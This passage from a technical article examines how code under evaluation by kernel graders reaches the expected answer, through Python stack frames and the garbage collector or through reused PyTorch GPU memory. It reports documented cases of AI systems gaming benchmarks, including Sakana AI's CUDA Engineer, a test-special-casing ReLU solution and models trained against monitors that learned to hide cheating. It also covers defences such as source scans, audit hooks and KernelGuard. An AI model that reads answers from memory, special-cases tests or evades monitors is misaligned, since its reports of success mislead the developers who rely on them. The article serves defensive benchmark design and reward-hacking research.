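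### Why Python allows this

Programmers need this access to see what their programs are doing. Debuggers, profilers (which measure where a program spends its time) and coverage tools (which record which lines a test has run) can register a function that Python calls as the program runs, passing it the current frame each time. Testing tools use frames to show the values of variables when a test fails, and error-reporting services can collect the same values from programs in use. After a crash in an interactive session, Python keeps the last error so that a programmer can open a debugger and examine the frames without running the program again.

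Removing these features would break tools that grader developers use themselves. The Python documentation describes some of the functions, including the one that returns a frame from the call stack, as being for "internal and specialized purposes only". Their names start with an underscore, which by convention marks them as not meant for outside use, but any program can still call them.

Python treats private data in the same way. An older version of *Classes*, a page in the official Python tutorial, explained that classes don't put up an absolute barrier and instead "rely on the politeness of the user". If an attribute's name starts with two underscores, Python adds the name of the class to it, so `__expected` in a class called `Grader` becomes `_Grader__expected`. The purpose is to prevent accidental clashes between a class and others built on it. Code outside the class gets an error if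 it uses the short name, but Python's style guide, quoted in *Tutorial doesn't discourage name mangling* (Melotti, 2011), notes that an "insistent user could still gain access" by writing out the longer one. *Advanced Lesson 2*, from a Python course at Imperial College London, also tells students that no variables in Python are really private.

Renaming the attribute is even less effective against a search by type and shape, which ignores names. A grader would need something like file permissions, which the operating system checks each time a program tries to open a file. Python has no such check for variables, so it returns `expected` whether the request comes from pdb, the grader or the candidate. Attempts to confine untrusted code from inside the language also have a poor record.

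## How can an answer be read from leftover GPU memory?

Candidate code can also receive the answer without searching for it. When the code allocates GPU memory through PyTorch, it may get a block that the reference implementation has just freed, with the old values still in it. If the candidate returns that memory as its output, the output matches the reference answer.

### How PyTorch reuses GPU memory

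Asking the GPU's driver for memory is slow, and giving memory back can force a program to wait for the GPU to finish its queued work. A neural network creates and discards tensors constantly, so PyTorch uses a caching allocator, which keeps memory that the program no longer needs and hands it out again. It works roughly like this:

1. The program asks for a new tensor. The allocator rounds the size up slightly and looks for the smallest free block that is large enough.
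2. If there is no such block, the allocator gets more memory from the driver, often a larger piece than it needs, and splits it.
3. When the last reference to a tensor disappears, the allocator marks the tensor's block as free. It normally neither returns the block to the driver nor erases the contents.
4. The next request of a suitable size gets the block, with the old numbers still in it.

Whether the program can read those numbers depends on how it creates the tensor. `torch.zeros` overwrites them with zeros, but `torch.empty` leaves them in place, so the new tensor is uninitialised. Programmers writing fast kernels usually choose `torch.empty` for the output because the kernel will write every entry anyway, and filling the tensor first would waste time. An uninitialised output is therefore not a sign of cheating, and it causes trouble only when the kernel leaves some entries unwritten.

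Each process has its own caching allocator, so this kind of reuse happens between pieces of code in the same process. (Memory that one process leaves behind for another is a separate problem.)

### A kernel that does nothing and passes

Suppose the task is to multiply two lower-triangular matrices, A and B, which have only zeros above the diagonal. Each is 1,024 × 1,024 with 4-byte entries, so each takes up 4 MiB. The reference implementation does the job in two steps:

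```
product  = A × B
expected = lower_triangle(product)    # a new tensor, with zeros above the diagonal
```

The second step doesn't change the product, because every entry above the diagonal is already zero. The entry in row i and column j is the sum of A[i,k] × B[k,j] over all k. A[i,k] is zero unless k ≤ i, and B[k,j] is zero unless k ≥ j. Above the diagonal, j is greater than i, so no k meets both conditions. The intermediate product therefore equals the expected output.

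Now suppose that PyTorch has four blocks of 4 MiB and uses the first free one:

```
                           block 1   block 2   block 3              block 4
grader makes the inputs    A         B         free                 free
reference multiplies       A         B         product              free
reference takes triangle   A         B         product              expected
reference returns          A         B         free (has answer)    expected
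candidate asks for output  A         B         output (has answer)  expected
```

When the reference implementation returns, nothing refers to `product`, so block 3 becomes free. The candidate then allocates an uninitialised 4 MiB output and gets block 3. It launches a kernel that writes nothing, then returns the tensor. The grader compares block 3 with block 4, finds them equal, and records a run time for a kernel that did no work.

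The leak came from a temporary value inside the reference implementation, which the grader's author may not have known existed. There was no mistake in how the grader handled `expected`, which stayed in block 4 throughout.

A kernel that writes only part of its output passes in the same way. If it correctly computes the first 512 rows but a bug makes it skip the rest, the old product supplies the missing rows. New random inputs don't prevent this either, because the reference implementation runs on them first.

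The candidate may not get the block that held the answer, because another tensor may take it first or the candidate may request a different size. But a grader usually repeats the same steps in the same order, so a candidate that gets the right block once will probably get it again.

### METR and KernelBench

METR found a case in February 2025 while testing how well models could speed up KernelBench tasks. According to METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering*, staff who inspected the solutions removed one result that was "way too fast". They believed `torch.empty` had given the candidate the same memory that the reference solution had used, so the candidate got the answer "for free". METR doesn't say whether that memory had held the final output or an intermediate result.

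Stanford Scaling Intelligence's *KernelBench v0.1*, a post announcing a revised version of the benchmark, lists kernels that compute nothing among common reward hacks. Their output is in the memory region that the reference implementation used, so it looks correct. The post doesn't give the number of such kernels or a way to stop them. According to the post, some of the original tasks had redundant steps, such as a second normalisation that had no effect. In such a task, the intermediate result of the first normalisation already matches the expected output, like the product in the example above.

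The most specific account is in *Kevin*, by Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), who found a bug in KernelBench's evaluation code while training a kernel-writing model on 180 of the benchmark's tasks. The reference implementation ran immediately before the tested kernel, which reused the reference's output tensor, so a kernel that computed only part of the output could still pass.

Taken literally, this means that the memory holding the reference's output was free when the candidate ran, because the allocator doesn't hand out a block that is still in use. This could happen if the evaluation code had copied the output elsewhere and discarded the original. But *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) quotes the line in which KernelBench compares outputs, and that line uses the candidate's and reference's tensors directly, so both must be in memory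 at that point. If the version that Baronio and colleagues used worked the same way, the leaked block more likely held an intermediate result that equalled the output.

These cases probably understate how often reuse occurred, because people tend to investigate only absurd speedups. Stanford Scaling Intelligence suggests comparing each running time with the fastest the hardware could achieve. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices of 2-byte numbers takes about 137 billion operations, and NVIDIA's H100 GPU can do at most about 990 trillion per second, so any time below 0.138 milliseconds is impossible. A kernel that does nothing on a large task fails this test, but one that skips half its output might only look twice as fast as it is, which can be plausible.

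### Sakana AI's CUDA Engineer

The best-known case became public in the same month as METR's. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, announced a system called the AI CUDA Engineer. It uses language models to translate PyTorch code into CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for GPU programming, and then repeatedly try to make it faster. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) claimed speedups of up to 381 times for an operation called instance normalisation and 147 times for lower-triangular matrix multiplication.

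The second figure should have looked suspicious. Multiplying two lower-triangular n × n matrices takes about n³/6 multiplications if the program skips every zero, compared with n³ for ordinary matrices, so skipping the zeros can make it about 6 times faster at the same rate of arithmetic. A kernel could gain more by using the hardware better, but PyTorch's matrix multiplication is already well optimised, so this is unlikely to explain a 147-fold speedup.

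A Twitter user, @main_horse, tested the published kernels and found that the system had cheated. In their corrected paper, Lange and colleagues credit this user and say that the system had found a "memory exploit in the evaluation code", which let it avoid the correctness check "in a small percentage of cases". The figures 381 and 147 no longer appear in the abstract. In one of the corrected paper's experiments, the best kernel for the lower-triangular task was about 4.5 times as fast as PyTorch.

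A few days later, Sakana AI apologised and said that the system could also find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. Its statement, quoted in Halfacree (2025), *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, also changed "a small percentage of cases" to "a number of cases".

Neither the statement nor the corrected paper identifies the leaked buffer. Halfacree's original article comes closest, reporting that the system cheated by reusing results from an earlier PyTorch run. For the lower-triangular task, the intermediate product is a likely candidate. KernelBench's reference code for that task multiplies the full matrices and then discards the upper triangle, as in the example above, so the freed product would have been a complete answer. This is an inference from the task, and it doesn't explain the 381-fold speedup on instance normalisation.

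The company's wording also caused some confusion. In *Import AI 401*, Clark (2025) attributed the sentence about the memory exploit to the Twitter user and took it to mean that the system had given itself a high score "without actually testing". If the exploit was memory reuse, the evaluation code did test the kernels, comparing two tensors and correctly finding that they matched.

For the same reason, some sensible precautions wouldn't have helped. The corrected paper says the team checked its top kernels for accuracy over a range of inputs, but a do-nothing kernel can pass all of those checks if the reference implementation runs first on every input.

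The median speedup over all 250 tasks was 1.34 in both the first version and the corrected one, because a few enormous false results hardly move a median. The median therefore gave a reasonable idea of the system's performance, but the headline figures were far off.

The remaining headline figures were still unsound after the memory exploit was removed. The corrected abstract still included speedups of at least 50 times for diagonal matrix multiplication and for some combined operations with 3D convolutions. In September 2025, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presented a revised system and listed 88 of KernelBench's 200 easier tasks as compromised. The list includes diagonal matrix multiplication and the two convolution tasks with the largest speedups in the February paper. Excluding the compromised tasks reduced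 the revised system's average speedup from 3.13 to 1.49.

The list concerns flaws in the tasks themselves, so that drop doesn't measure memory reuse. The diagonal task has a slow reference that does a full matrix multiplication when scaling each row would be enough. One of the convolution tasks applies softmax to a list with only one number. Softmax turns a list of numbers into proportions that add up to 1, so the answer is always 1, and the winning kernel had that value written into it.

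### Accident or deliberate search?

A do-nothing kernel that passes isn't necessarily an attempt to cheat. The model may have made a mistake in a real kernel, such as launching too few threads to cover the output. If the grader didn't leak the answer, the unwritten entries would contain junk and the kernel would fail. When they happen to contain the answer, the kernel passes and the model gets no signal that anything is wrong.

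*How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* describes a similar accident with a different cause. A softmax kernel wrote only 0.3% of its output, yet it passed and appeared to be 283 times faster than PyTorch. It arose without any pressure to optimise. Each row had 393,216 entries that should have added up to 1, so a typical correct value was about 0.0000025. The benchmark's tolerance was 0.01, so even an output full of zeros would have passed. The kernel can't have reused the reference's output, because its rows added up to 0.0026 instead of 1.

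A candidate searching deliberately could request several uninitialised tensors of the right size and check a few entries of each to find the answer, which no ordinary kernel has a reason to do. Similar evidence helps identify intent in other exploits. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) describes a GPT-5.5 solution for ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. The benchmark's inputs were all positive, so ReLU left them unchanged. If the input matched the known test configuration, the solution returned it untouched, for a speedup of 374 times. Otherwise it ran a genuine kernel. A bug is unlikely to produce both a special case for the test and working code for everything else.

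The recorded cases of memory reuse lack that kind of evidence. METR's description suggests an accident. Sakana AI says its system "found" an exploit, but an automated search can find one without any of its models understanding it.

The allocator's predictable behavior also helps candidates that store a result and return it during the timed runs. If a grader creates and frees the same tensors in a loop, each new input may have the same address as the last, so the candidate can use that address to look up the stored result. *SOL-ExecBench* prevents this by placing tensors 256 bytes further along in memory on each iteration.

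### Why selection favours both

A system that keeps whatever scores best can select a kernel that picks up the answer from memory, whether or not this was intended. METR's agent made 300 attempts per problem with most models. If one attempt in 200 accidentally picked up the answer, and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one in 300 doing so would be 78%. Such a kernel does no work, so it would likely be the fastest, and the search would report it.

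Later attempts built on earlier ones, which makes the problem worse. METR's agent chose earlier attempts by their speedup and started new ones from them. Sakana AI's system put up to five correct kernels in the prompt for the next round, ordered from slowest to fastest. A do-nothing kernel that passed the check would go last, as the best example to learn from.

Reinforcement learning can amplify the accident further. Baronio and colleagues gave a correct kernel a score of 0.3 plus its speedup, and an incorrect one 0. In their simpler training method, the model made 16 attempts at each task, and the training software measured each score against the group:

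advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose seven attempts fail, eight are correct but no faster than PyTorch, and one does nothing but passes with a speedup of 100. Their scores are 0, 1.3 and 100.3 respectively, with a mean of about 6.9 across the 16 attempts. The do-nothing kernel gets an advantage of nearly 4, the failures get about −0.3, and the correct kernels get about −0.2, so training discourages correct work almost as strongly as failure.

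If the other 15 attempts all fail, the one that passes gets the same advantage of nearly 4 whatever its speed, so the effect doesn't need an extreme speedup. Baronio and colleagues observed this pattern with other hacks. When a model can't yet write correct kernels, the hacked ones are probably the only ones with a positive reward, so training reinforces them disproportionately. If a model reads leftover answers by accident more than once, such training can turn the accident into a repeated behavior, though they fixed the memory bug and don't report how often it occurred.

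### Three remedies and the leaks they stop

The grader can keep the expected output allocated until the comparison is finished, so the allocator can't reuse that memory for the submitted code. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* uses this safeguard. This safeguard doesn't protect intermediate results inside the reference implementation, so the do-nothing kernel in the triangular example would still pass.

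Another remedy is to fill the output with invalid values before the candidate runs. The grader allocates the output tensor itself, fills it with NaN ("not a number", a special value that normally fails any comparison) and passes it to the candidate to write into. Any entry the candidate leaves unwritten then causes a failure, whatever the memory held before. Integer formats have no NaN, so the grader has to choose a number that can't be right. True-or-false outputs have no such value, so the grader can instead run the candidate twice, filling the output with "true" the first time and "false" the second.

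This is harder if the candidate allocates its own output, as KernelBench solutions do. PyTorch has a debugging setting that fills new uninitialised tensors with NaN, which would catch accidental reads of leftover memory. Code written to cheat could switch the setting off, because it runs in the same process as the grader.

The grader should also refill the output before each timed run and check it afterwards. SOL-ExecBench reports a kernel that did its work only once, while the GPU's commands were being recorded for later replay. A mistake with streams left the recording empty. The kernel passed the correctness check because the first pass had left correct results in the output buffer, but the timed replays then did nothing.

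The third remedy is to run the candidate before the reference implementation, as Baronio and colleagues did. The reference hasn't yet computed anything from these inputs, so there is no expected output or intermediate result for the candidate to find. The grader has to keep its own copy of the inputs. Otherwise a candidate could change them, for instance to zeros, and the reference would compute the answer to an easier problem.

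The order has to hold for the whole process. If the grader has already timed the reference on the same inputs, the old results may still be in free memory blocks, so each check needs new inputs. New inputs aren't enough when the output hardly depends on them, because an old answer is still close enough to pass. METR removed or changed KernelBench tasks with this flaw.

| What the candidate returns | Keep expected output allocated | Fill output with invalid values | Run candidate first, on new inputs |
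|---|---|---|---|
| Unwritten memory that held the expected output | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it |
| Unwritten memory that held an intermediate result | No | Stops it | Stops it |
| A copy of an intermediate result found by searching free blocks | No | No | Stops it |
| Unwritten zeros that pass because the correct values are tiny | No | Stops it | No |

Together, filling the output and running the candidate first cover every row, and neither has to slow the timed part of the run. Keeping the expected output allocated is the weakest of the three defenses. It also leaves a live tensor in the process that the candidate can find through a stack frame or the garbage collector.

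## Can a grader detect or forbid the search for answers?

A grader that leaves the answer in memory can still try to catch code that looks for it. Legitimate programs rarely need to read their caller's variables or list every object in memory, so such a search is suspicious. Some graders check the source code for signs of it before running the program, while others test or watch the program as it runs.

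### Scanning the source code

The most detailed published check of this kind is in SWE-fficiency, a benchmark of 498 tasks from nine Python libraries, including NumPy and pandas. The model gets a library's code and a slow example program (the workload), and has to make the workload faster without breaking the library's own tests. Ma, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-FFICIENCY* that some patches sped up the workload only when they detected that the benchmark was timing it, so an ordinary user of the library would have seen no improvement. These patches searched the call stack for Python's timing module, `timeit`, or for a function named `workload`. If they found either, they took a shortcut or reused stored results.

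These patches searched for their caller rather than a stored answer, but they started the same way as code that looks for `expected` in the toy grader. Both get a stack frame and follow its link to the caller, so a check for one can also catch the other.

Ma and colleagues start from the principle that a genuine speed improvement never depends on which code called the function. They do allow code that adapts to the size or type of its input, because human experts often write such code. The only exception they found among the benchmark's expert-written reference solutions is a pandas patch that speeds up a function whose job is to inspect the stack.

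The check works like this:

1. It lists the lines that the patch adds to each file.
2. It sets aside new files that nothing else in the patch imports. Models often leave debugging scripts behind, and these may inspect the stack without affecting the library.
3. It parses each remaining file, as it stands after the patch, into a syntax tree, the structured form of a program that Python builds before compiling it. It then searches the tree for forbidden operations.
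4. It ignores anything it finds on lines that the patch didn't add, because many mature libraries inspect the stack for legitimate reasons.
5. If any findings remain, the patch counts as incorrect, however fast it is.

A syntax tree is more reliable than a text search because it shows what a name refers to:

```
import inspect as ins           # "ins" now means inspect
frame = ins.currentframe()      # resolves to inspect.currentframe: forbidden
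note = "inspect.currentframe"   # just a string: no finding
```

A text search for `inspect.currentframe` would miss the second line and flag the third. These are the forbidden operations, grouped by what code could use them for:

| Use | What the check flags |
|---|---|
| Getting the current frame | `sys._getframe` and `inspect.currentframe` |
| Listing the frames on the stack | `inspect.stack` and `inspect.getouterframes`; in `traceback`, the functions that walk, print, format or extract the stack |
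| Reading frames that an error has saved | `inspect.getinnerframes` and `inspect.trace` |
| Finding out which code a frame or function belongs to | `inspect.getsourcefile`, `inspect.getsource` and `inspect.getframeinfo` |
| Receiving each frame as the program runs | `sys.setprofile` and `sys.settrace` |
| Searching through live objects | `gc.get_objects` and `gc.get_referrers` |
| Moving from an object to a frame | The attributes `tb_frame` (errors), `f_back` (callers), and `ag_frame` and `gi_frame` (generators) |
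| Disguising an import | Loading a module such as `inspect` by passing its name as a string |

Submitted code can use the two `gc` functions to find an expected output that isn't in any stack frame, so the list covers some searches for answers even though Ma and colleagues wrote it for a different exploit.

The check rejected the known cheating patches, which was almost bound to happen because it was designed around them. It also raised no false alarms on the 498 expert patches, which is more useful to know, though the paper doesn't explain how the pandas exception passed. This suggests a false-alarm rate below about 1% for code like the experts', but models may write code differently.

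Graders for GPU kernels also scan source code, but mostly for different things than SWE-fficiency does. The scan in *KernelGenBench* (Zang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) blocks calls to existing implementations of the operation, along with `ctypes` and some ways of loading code dynamically. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* describes a scan that rejects candidates if they have no CUDA kernel of their own, patch the timing or evaluation code, or change their inputs in place. The lists differ because each team mainly forbade the cheating it had seen or read about.

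Source checks also have gaps that a longer list wouldn't close. A Python program can construct the name of a function or attribute as it runs, so the name need not appear in the source. No scan can predict what every program will do, and when code is unclear, the scan must either let it through or risk rejecting legitimate code. In many kernel tasks, the candidate's C++ and CUDA code sits in the Python file as a string, so Python's parser doesn't analyze it. Checking only added lines leaves another gap, because a new line can call an existing library function that inspects the stack. Ma and colleagues accept this gap to avoid punishing legitimate use.

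### Physical limits and model judges

*KernelBot* is an online platform where people compete to write fast GPU code. Its evaluation code is public, so anyone can study it for weaknesses, and both human contestants and AI agents submitted code that cheated. *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard*, by Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues, describes a defence that starts with fixed rules, which experts wrote to catch known tricks. It also rejects running times that the hardware couldn't achieve, such as a time below 0.138 milliseconds in the earlier matrix example. Finally, a language model with access to tools looks for cheating that the rules miss. Each case it finds with high confidence becomes a new fixed rule, which a person can inspect and which takes almost no compute to run.

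Baslak and colleagues used KernelGuard in three competitions for AMD hardware. Before they added it, 4,889 of 141,800 submissions (3.45%) contained hacks, compared with 152 of 40,998 (0.37%) afterwards. The two periods together lasted 32 days.

That is a ninefold fall, but it's hard to say how much of it KernelGuard caused. The figures include no comparison group that competed without the tool over the same days, and contestants and their methods can change a lot during a competition. The figures also count submissions, not people. An agent that resubmits a hacked kernel a thousand times adds a thousand to the total, so much of the fall could have happened because a few cheats who submitted often left the competition.

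Neither figure includes undetected hacks. If contestants had responded by switching to tricks that KernelGuard misses, the measured rate would still have fallen. They may not have to guess which tricks those are, because the detector's rules are available as a Python package, also called *KernelGuard*. AI agents can call the package as a tool, so an agent could check its own kernel before submitting it.

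Code that copies an answer can also stay within the physical limit. If the reference implementation in that example takes 1 millisecond, a candidate that returns a copy after 0.2 milliseconds gets a speedup of 5, which looks impressive but possible.

Stricter rules would catch more cheating, and the package includes a stricter profile for review. But as cheating becomes rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of flagged submissions. For example, a detector that catches 90% of hacks and wrongly flags 1% of honest submissions would flag about 4,400 hacks and 1,370 honest submissions in the first period. In the second period, it would flag about 137 hacks and 408 honest submissions, so three out of four flags would be false.

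A language model can notice suspicious code without a rule for it. In *KernelBench-Verified*, two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, separately reviewed 453 kernels that had passed a stricter set of hidden tests and beaten a stronger baseline. Each model had the reference implementation, the kernel's source and its measured speedup. The audit confirmed six hacks that the tests had missed, but it can't measure how many hacks both models missed.

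*SOL-ExecBench* uses a model to review the source code and runs further checks during execution. Together these rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total. The most common violation was doing the arithmetic at lower precision than the task required (259 submissions), followed by patching the timing functions (134). None of the seven types of exploit listed in the paper is a search for the expected output. Agents may not have tried one, or the checks may not have been designed to detect it.

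A model's suspicion is more convincing if it comes with a test that anyone can run. In *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent reviews code that has already passed a benchmark's tests, looking for ordinary defects as well as hard-coded answers and code that detects a test environment. For each flaw it suspects, the agent must write a test that the submitted code fails and the reference solution passes. A second agent then discards tests that demand more than the task asked for. This process rejected 1,545 of 4,487 passing solutions (34.4%), many of them for ordinary mistakes rather than cheating.

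The equivalent test for copied answers would be to run the code in a process that never contained the answer. Code that can only copy would fail, but code that computes the answer when it finds nothing to copy would pass, though it might run noticeably slower than it did in the grader.

### Switching the kernel off

Zang and colleagues' benchmark requires a Triton kernel for each task, and it checks more directly whether the candidate's output depends on that kernel, using a test they call "ghost replay". The evaluator runs the candidate normally and saves the output. It then replaces the kernel in memory with a function that does nothing and runs the candidate again. If the output is the same, the candidate fails because the kernel contributed nothing to it.

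The test can catch copied answers as well as calls to existing libraries, but it depends on what the kernel does:

| Candidate | Output with its kernel switched off | Result of the replay test |
|---|---|---|
| The kernel does the whole computation | Wrong | Passes |
| A library computes the output, and the kernel is decorative | Correct | Fails |
| The code finds the answer in memory, and the kernel is decorative | Correct, if the answer is still there | Fails |
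| The code finds the answer in memory, and the kernel copies it to the output | Wrong | Passes |
| The kernel does part of the work, and a library does the rest | Wrong | Passes |

The test shows whether the output depends on the kernel, but not whether the kernel computed all of it. In a task to compute Huber loss, a measure of prediction error, Zang and colleagues' source scan detected a candidate that calculated the individual errors in Triton but left the averaging to PyTorch.

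Values left in GPU memory might also make an honest kernel fail. When its kernel is switched off, an honest candidate returns an output it never wrote to. If PyTorch gives that output a block of memory that still holds the correct values, the two outputs match and the kernel appears to do nothing. Filling the output with invalid values before the second run would prevent this.

The replay test is one of three checks. The source scan runs first, and on NVIDIA hardware a profiler also confirms that a Triton kernel ran. Together, the checks caught 13 submissions when models had one attempt at each task, and 30 when they had up to five. Of those 30, 29 were on standard PyTorch operations, where a ready-made version is easy to call. In one example, the code called PyTorch's loss function and defined a Triton kernel that did nothing useful. The cases that Zang and colleagues describe all reused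 library code, so they don't show how well the checks work against code that searches memory for the answers.

### Watching the program run

Python can report certain operations as they happen. An audit hook is a function that Python calls whenever a program does something on a built-in list, such as importing a module, opening a file or asking for a stack frame. Dower (2018), in *PEP 578*, proposed these hooks, which arrived in Python 3.8, to let monitoring and security tools see what Python programs were doing. This is a minimal one:

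```
def watch(event, args):
    if event == "sys._getframe":
        raise RuntimeError("call stack inspected")

sys.addaudithook(watch)
```

If the candidate then calls `sys._getframe`, the hook raises an error and the candidate doesn't get the frame. Disguising the call in the source makes no difference, because Python reports the event under its usual name. Python has no function for removing a hook. Dower's proposal also includes events for access to arbitrary memory through `ctypes` and for some kinds of monkey-patching.

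The hook above would be too strict, because legitimate code also requests frames. Python's logging module, for example, looks up its caller to record which line wrote a message. A grader could instead log the events and examine them later, which is closer to what Dower had in mind. He argues that detecting intruders matters more than blocking them early, since a blocked attacker generally switches to a method that is harder to detect.

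Logging helps only if the candidate can't interfere with it. *Clarify in docs that sys.addaudithook is not for sandboxes*, a change to Python's official documentation, warns that "malicious code can trivially disable or bypass hooks" added with that function. According to the documentation, at a minimum, a hook used for security must be added from C code before Python starts, and modules that can change arbitrary memory, such as `ctypes`, must be removed entirely.

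A GPU grader could meet the first condition but would struggle to meet the second. Compiled code in a submission can read and change memory without triggering any Python event, even when `ctypes` is unavailable. The grader may also need `ctypes`. Zang and colleagues forbid candidates from using it, but their baseline uses it to load cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix arithmetic.

The warning followed a security competition whose organisers had built a challenge around audit hooks. The challenge led to several reports to Python's security team. Victor Stinner, a Python core developer who posts on the bug tracker as vstinner (2021), had already spent three years trying to build a Python sandbox, an environment that confines untrusted code. He replied that the hooks worked as intended and that the documentation should say they weren't a sandbox. He wrote that audit events amount to a list of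 things to watch for, so they can't be "safe or complete by design".

### Attempts to confine Python from inside

Python used to include two modules for restricting untrusted code. `rexec` ran the code with restricted versions of the built-in functions, and `Bastion` wrapped an object so that code could use only its approved methods. Both depended on the code having no other way to get from the objects it was allowed to use to those it wasn't. Python 2.2 redesigned classes, which made it easier to get from an object to its class and from there to other parts of the program. In a 2009 thread on Python's developer mailing list, Benjamin Peterson wrote that these new-style classes had broken `rexec`. Python 2.3 disabled both modules, and Python 3 removed them.

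Stinner's project, pysandbox, also ran inside the ordinary interpreter and executed untrusted code in a new, empty namespace. Stinner (2011) explained in *Python jails* that it used a list of permitted built-in functions but a list of forbidden object attributes. A year later, in *Add a frozendict builtin type*, Stinner (2012) acknowledged that pysandbox relied mostly on forbidding things, so anything he forgot to forbid would be a vulnerability. He hoped to add pysandbox to Python once it was secure, and as a first step he proposed a dictionary type that code couldn't modify, but the proposal was unsuccessful.

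Stinner (2013) gave up on pysandbox in November 2013, after three years' work. In *The pysandbox project is broken*, he told his fellow developers that he was convinced the project was "broken by design". He added that others had warned him, but he had needed to find out for himself.

The protections had also made Python nearly unusable. Stinner, quoted in a reply by Nelson (2013), says that code in the sandbox couldn't even delete an entry from a dictionary, and that he had no general way to pass objects in from outside. He judged the sandbox impractical for anything more complicated than evaluating `1+(2*3)`. A kernel grader would need to pass tensors into the sandbox and let the candidate use PyTorch and a compiler there.

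Dower explains that such projects fail because Python itself often needs the functions that a sandbox has to restrict. For example, if a sandbox removes the ability to turn text into running code, Python can no longer import modules from source files. If the sandbox keeps that ability for imports, untrusted code has too many indirect ways to reach it.

A list of forbidden operations fails if it misses even one route to the answer. A new version of Python or PyTorch can also open a route that the list doesn't cover, as the redesigned classes did for `rexec`. A list of permitted operations is safer, but one short enough to check thoroughly probably leaves too little of Python for writing a fast kernel.

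The notice on the pysandbox project page recommends that developers "run python in a sandbox, not the opposite!" One version of this already existed for PyPy, an alternative implementation of Python. According to *Reviving restricted mode?* (Coghlan, 2014), the untrusted program has to send every request to the operating system through a host program in a separate process.

### When detection becomes a training penalty

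A check that misses some cheating is still useful on a benchmark, because it takes little effort and catches models that don't try to hide what they are doing. In training, though, if flagged code gets a reward of 0 and unflagged cheating gets full marks, training encourages whatever cheating the check misses.

Models can learn an exploit quickly when nothing discourages it, so a penalty is an obvious response. In *Steering RL Training*, a small model, Qwen3-4B, could earn its reward either by solving programming problems or by overwriting the function that tested its solutions. It learned to overwrite the function within about 80 to 100 training steps in every observed run, and ended up cheating 79% of the time.

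In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) show how it can backfire. They trained a larger model, Qwen3-8B, on a puzzle in which it has to combine a list of integers, using each one once, to reach a target. The model returns a solution and a function that tests it, and earns the reward if the test passes. It can cheat by returning a test that always passes, deleting the rule about using each number once, or substituting an easier puzzle.

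The researchers gave the training software a monitor that detected only tests that always pass. The model used such tests in most of its attempts when there was no penalty. A penalty made it stop using them completely, but it learned to delete the rule instead, in about 26% of attempts. A developer who relied on the monitor would have seen no cheating, because the monitor didn't detect these deletions. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference.

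Experiments with better detectors give a mixed picture. *hacktrace* (2026) also trained Qwen3-8B, with the reward

reward = R − λψ

where R is 1 if the code passes the visible tests and 0 otherwise, ψ is the detector's suspicion from 0 to 1, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 0.5, even a certain cheat earns 0.5, which is more than an honest failure earns. The penalty therefore has to be strong enough to make cheating unprofitable, as well as accurate.

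One detector in these experiments was based on the distinctive words in the code. Given one cheating solution and one honest one, it initially ranked the cheating one as more suspicious 96% of the time. When it was used as a penalty with λ = 10, that rate fell to 14% by step 240, far worse than guessing. The model had mostly stopped writing comments in its cheating code, and the detector now scored 339 of 344 cheating solutions below 0.5. Cheating rose again to 46% of the passing solutions in training.

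A second detector, trained on labels of the model's behaviour, still flagged 96% of those disguised solutions. In a separate run that used this detector as the penalty, with λ = 1, cheating was 30–39% after 120 steps but fell to 0.0% with longer training. The model also passed without cheating more often than it did under a penalty based on self-reports (21.3% against 12.5%). So a penalty can work if the model can't easily evade the detector. This is hard to know beforehand, because the word-based detector also did well until the model was trained against it.

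Some researchers use detectors only after training, so the model has no chance to learn to evade them during training. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) look for signs of reward hacking in a model's internal activity and use them to steer the finished model while it works.

### Learning the cheating in a part that can be removed

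Ward and colleagues propose a method called GRAFT that uses the monitor during training without changing the reward. The monitor decides which part of the model learns from each attempt:

1. The developers freeze the original model and add two sets of new neurons throughout it. One set is for behaviour they want to keep, the other for behaviour they will remove.
2. The model attempts the tasks with both sets switched on.
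3. If the monitor flags an attempt, only the removable set learns from it, with an update of double strength. Otherwise both sets learn.
4. The permanent set also trains by itself on separate tasks that offer no opportunity to cheat.
5. After training, the developers delete the removable set.

On the number puzzle, the full model used always-passing tests in up to 38% of attempts. Deleting the removable neurons cut cheating of every kind to nearly zero. On a version where cheating was impossible, the remaining model solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than the original. When Ward and colleagues let both sets of neurons learn from every attempt and then deleted one set, the model still cheated about 22% of the time, so the drop to nearly zero depended on the monitor's sorting.

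The permanent neurons didn't learn the two kinds of cheating that the monitor missed. Ward and colleagues' explanation is that the model was already earning the full reward with the cheating that the monitor could see. It had little to gain from trying anything else, so the other kinds never became common. A penalty removes that easy option and gives the model a reason to look for another.

They chose tasks on which they knew a penalty would backfire, so the 26% doesn't indicate how often this happens in practice. The monitors in their reinforcement-learning experiments also had simple blind spots, and the models had at most 8 billion parameters. They also trained a 32-billion-parameter model to imitate recorded solutions. Half of these solutions cheated, and only a fifth of the cheating ones were labeled. Even when told to cheat, the model cheated on none of 99 test tasks, whereas a model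 trained on perfectly filtered data cheated on about 30%. They did only one training run for each method.

GRAFT often produced a model that was worse at the real task than one trained with a penalty. In some settings the full model also ended up cheating on every attempt, so the permanent neurons had no honest work to learn from. This could easily happen with a kernel grader that leaks its answers, if the model can't yet write correct kernels.

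## Can the answer be kept away from code in the same process?

A grader doesn't have to detect a search for the answer if the answer isn't in memory while the candidate runs. Its author could remove the expected output beforehand, compute it only afterwards, or check the candidate's work without an expected output. In all three designs, the candidate still runs in the grader's process.

### Keeping, freeing and erasing

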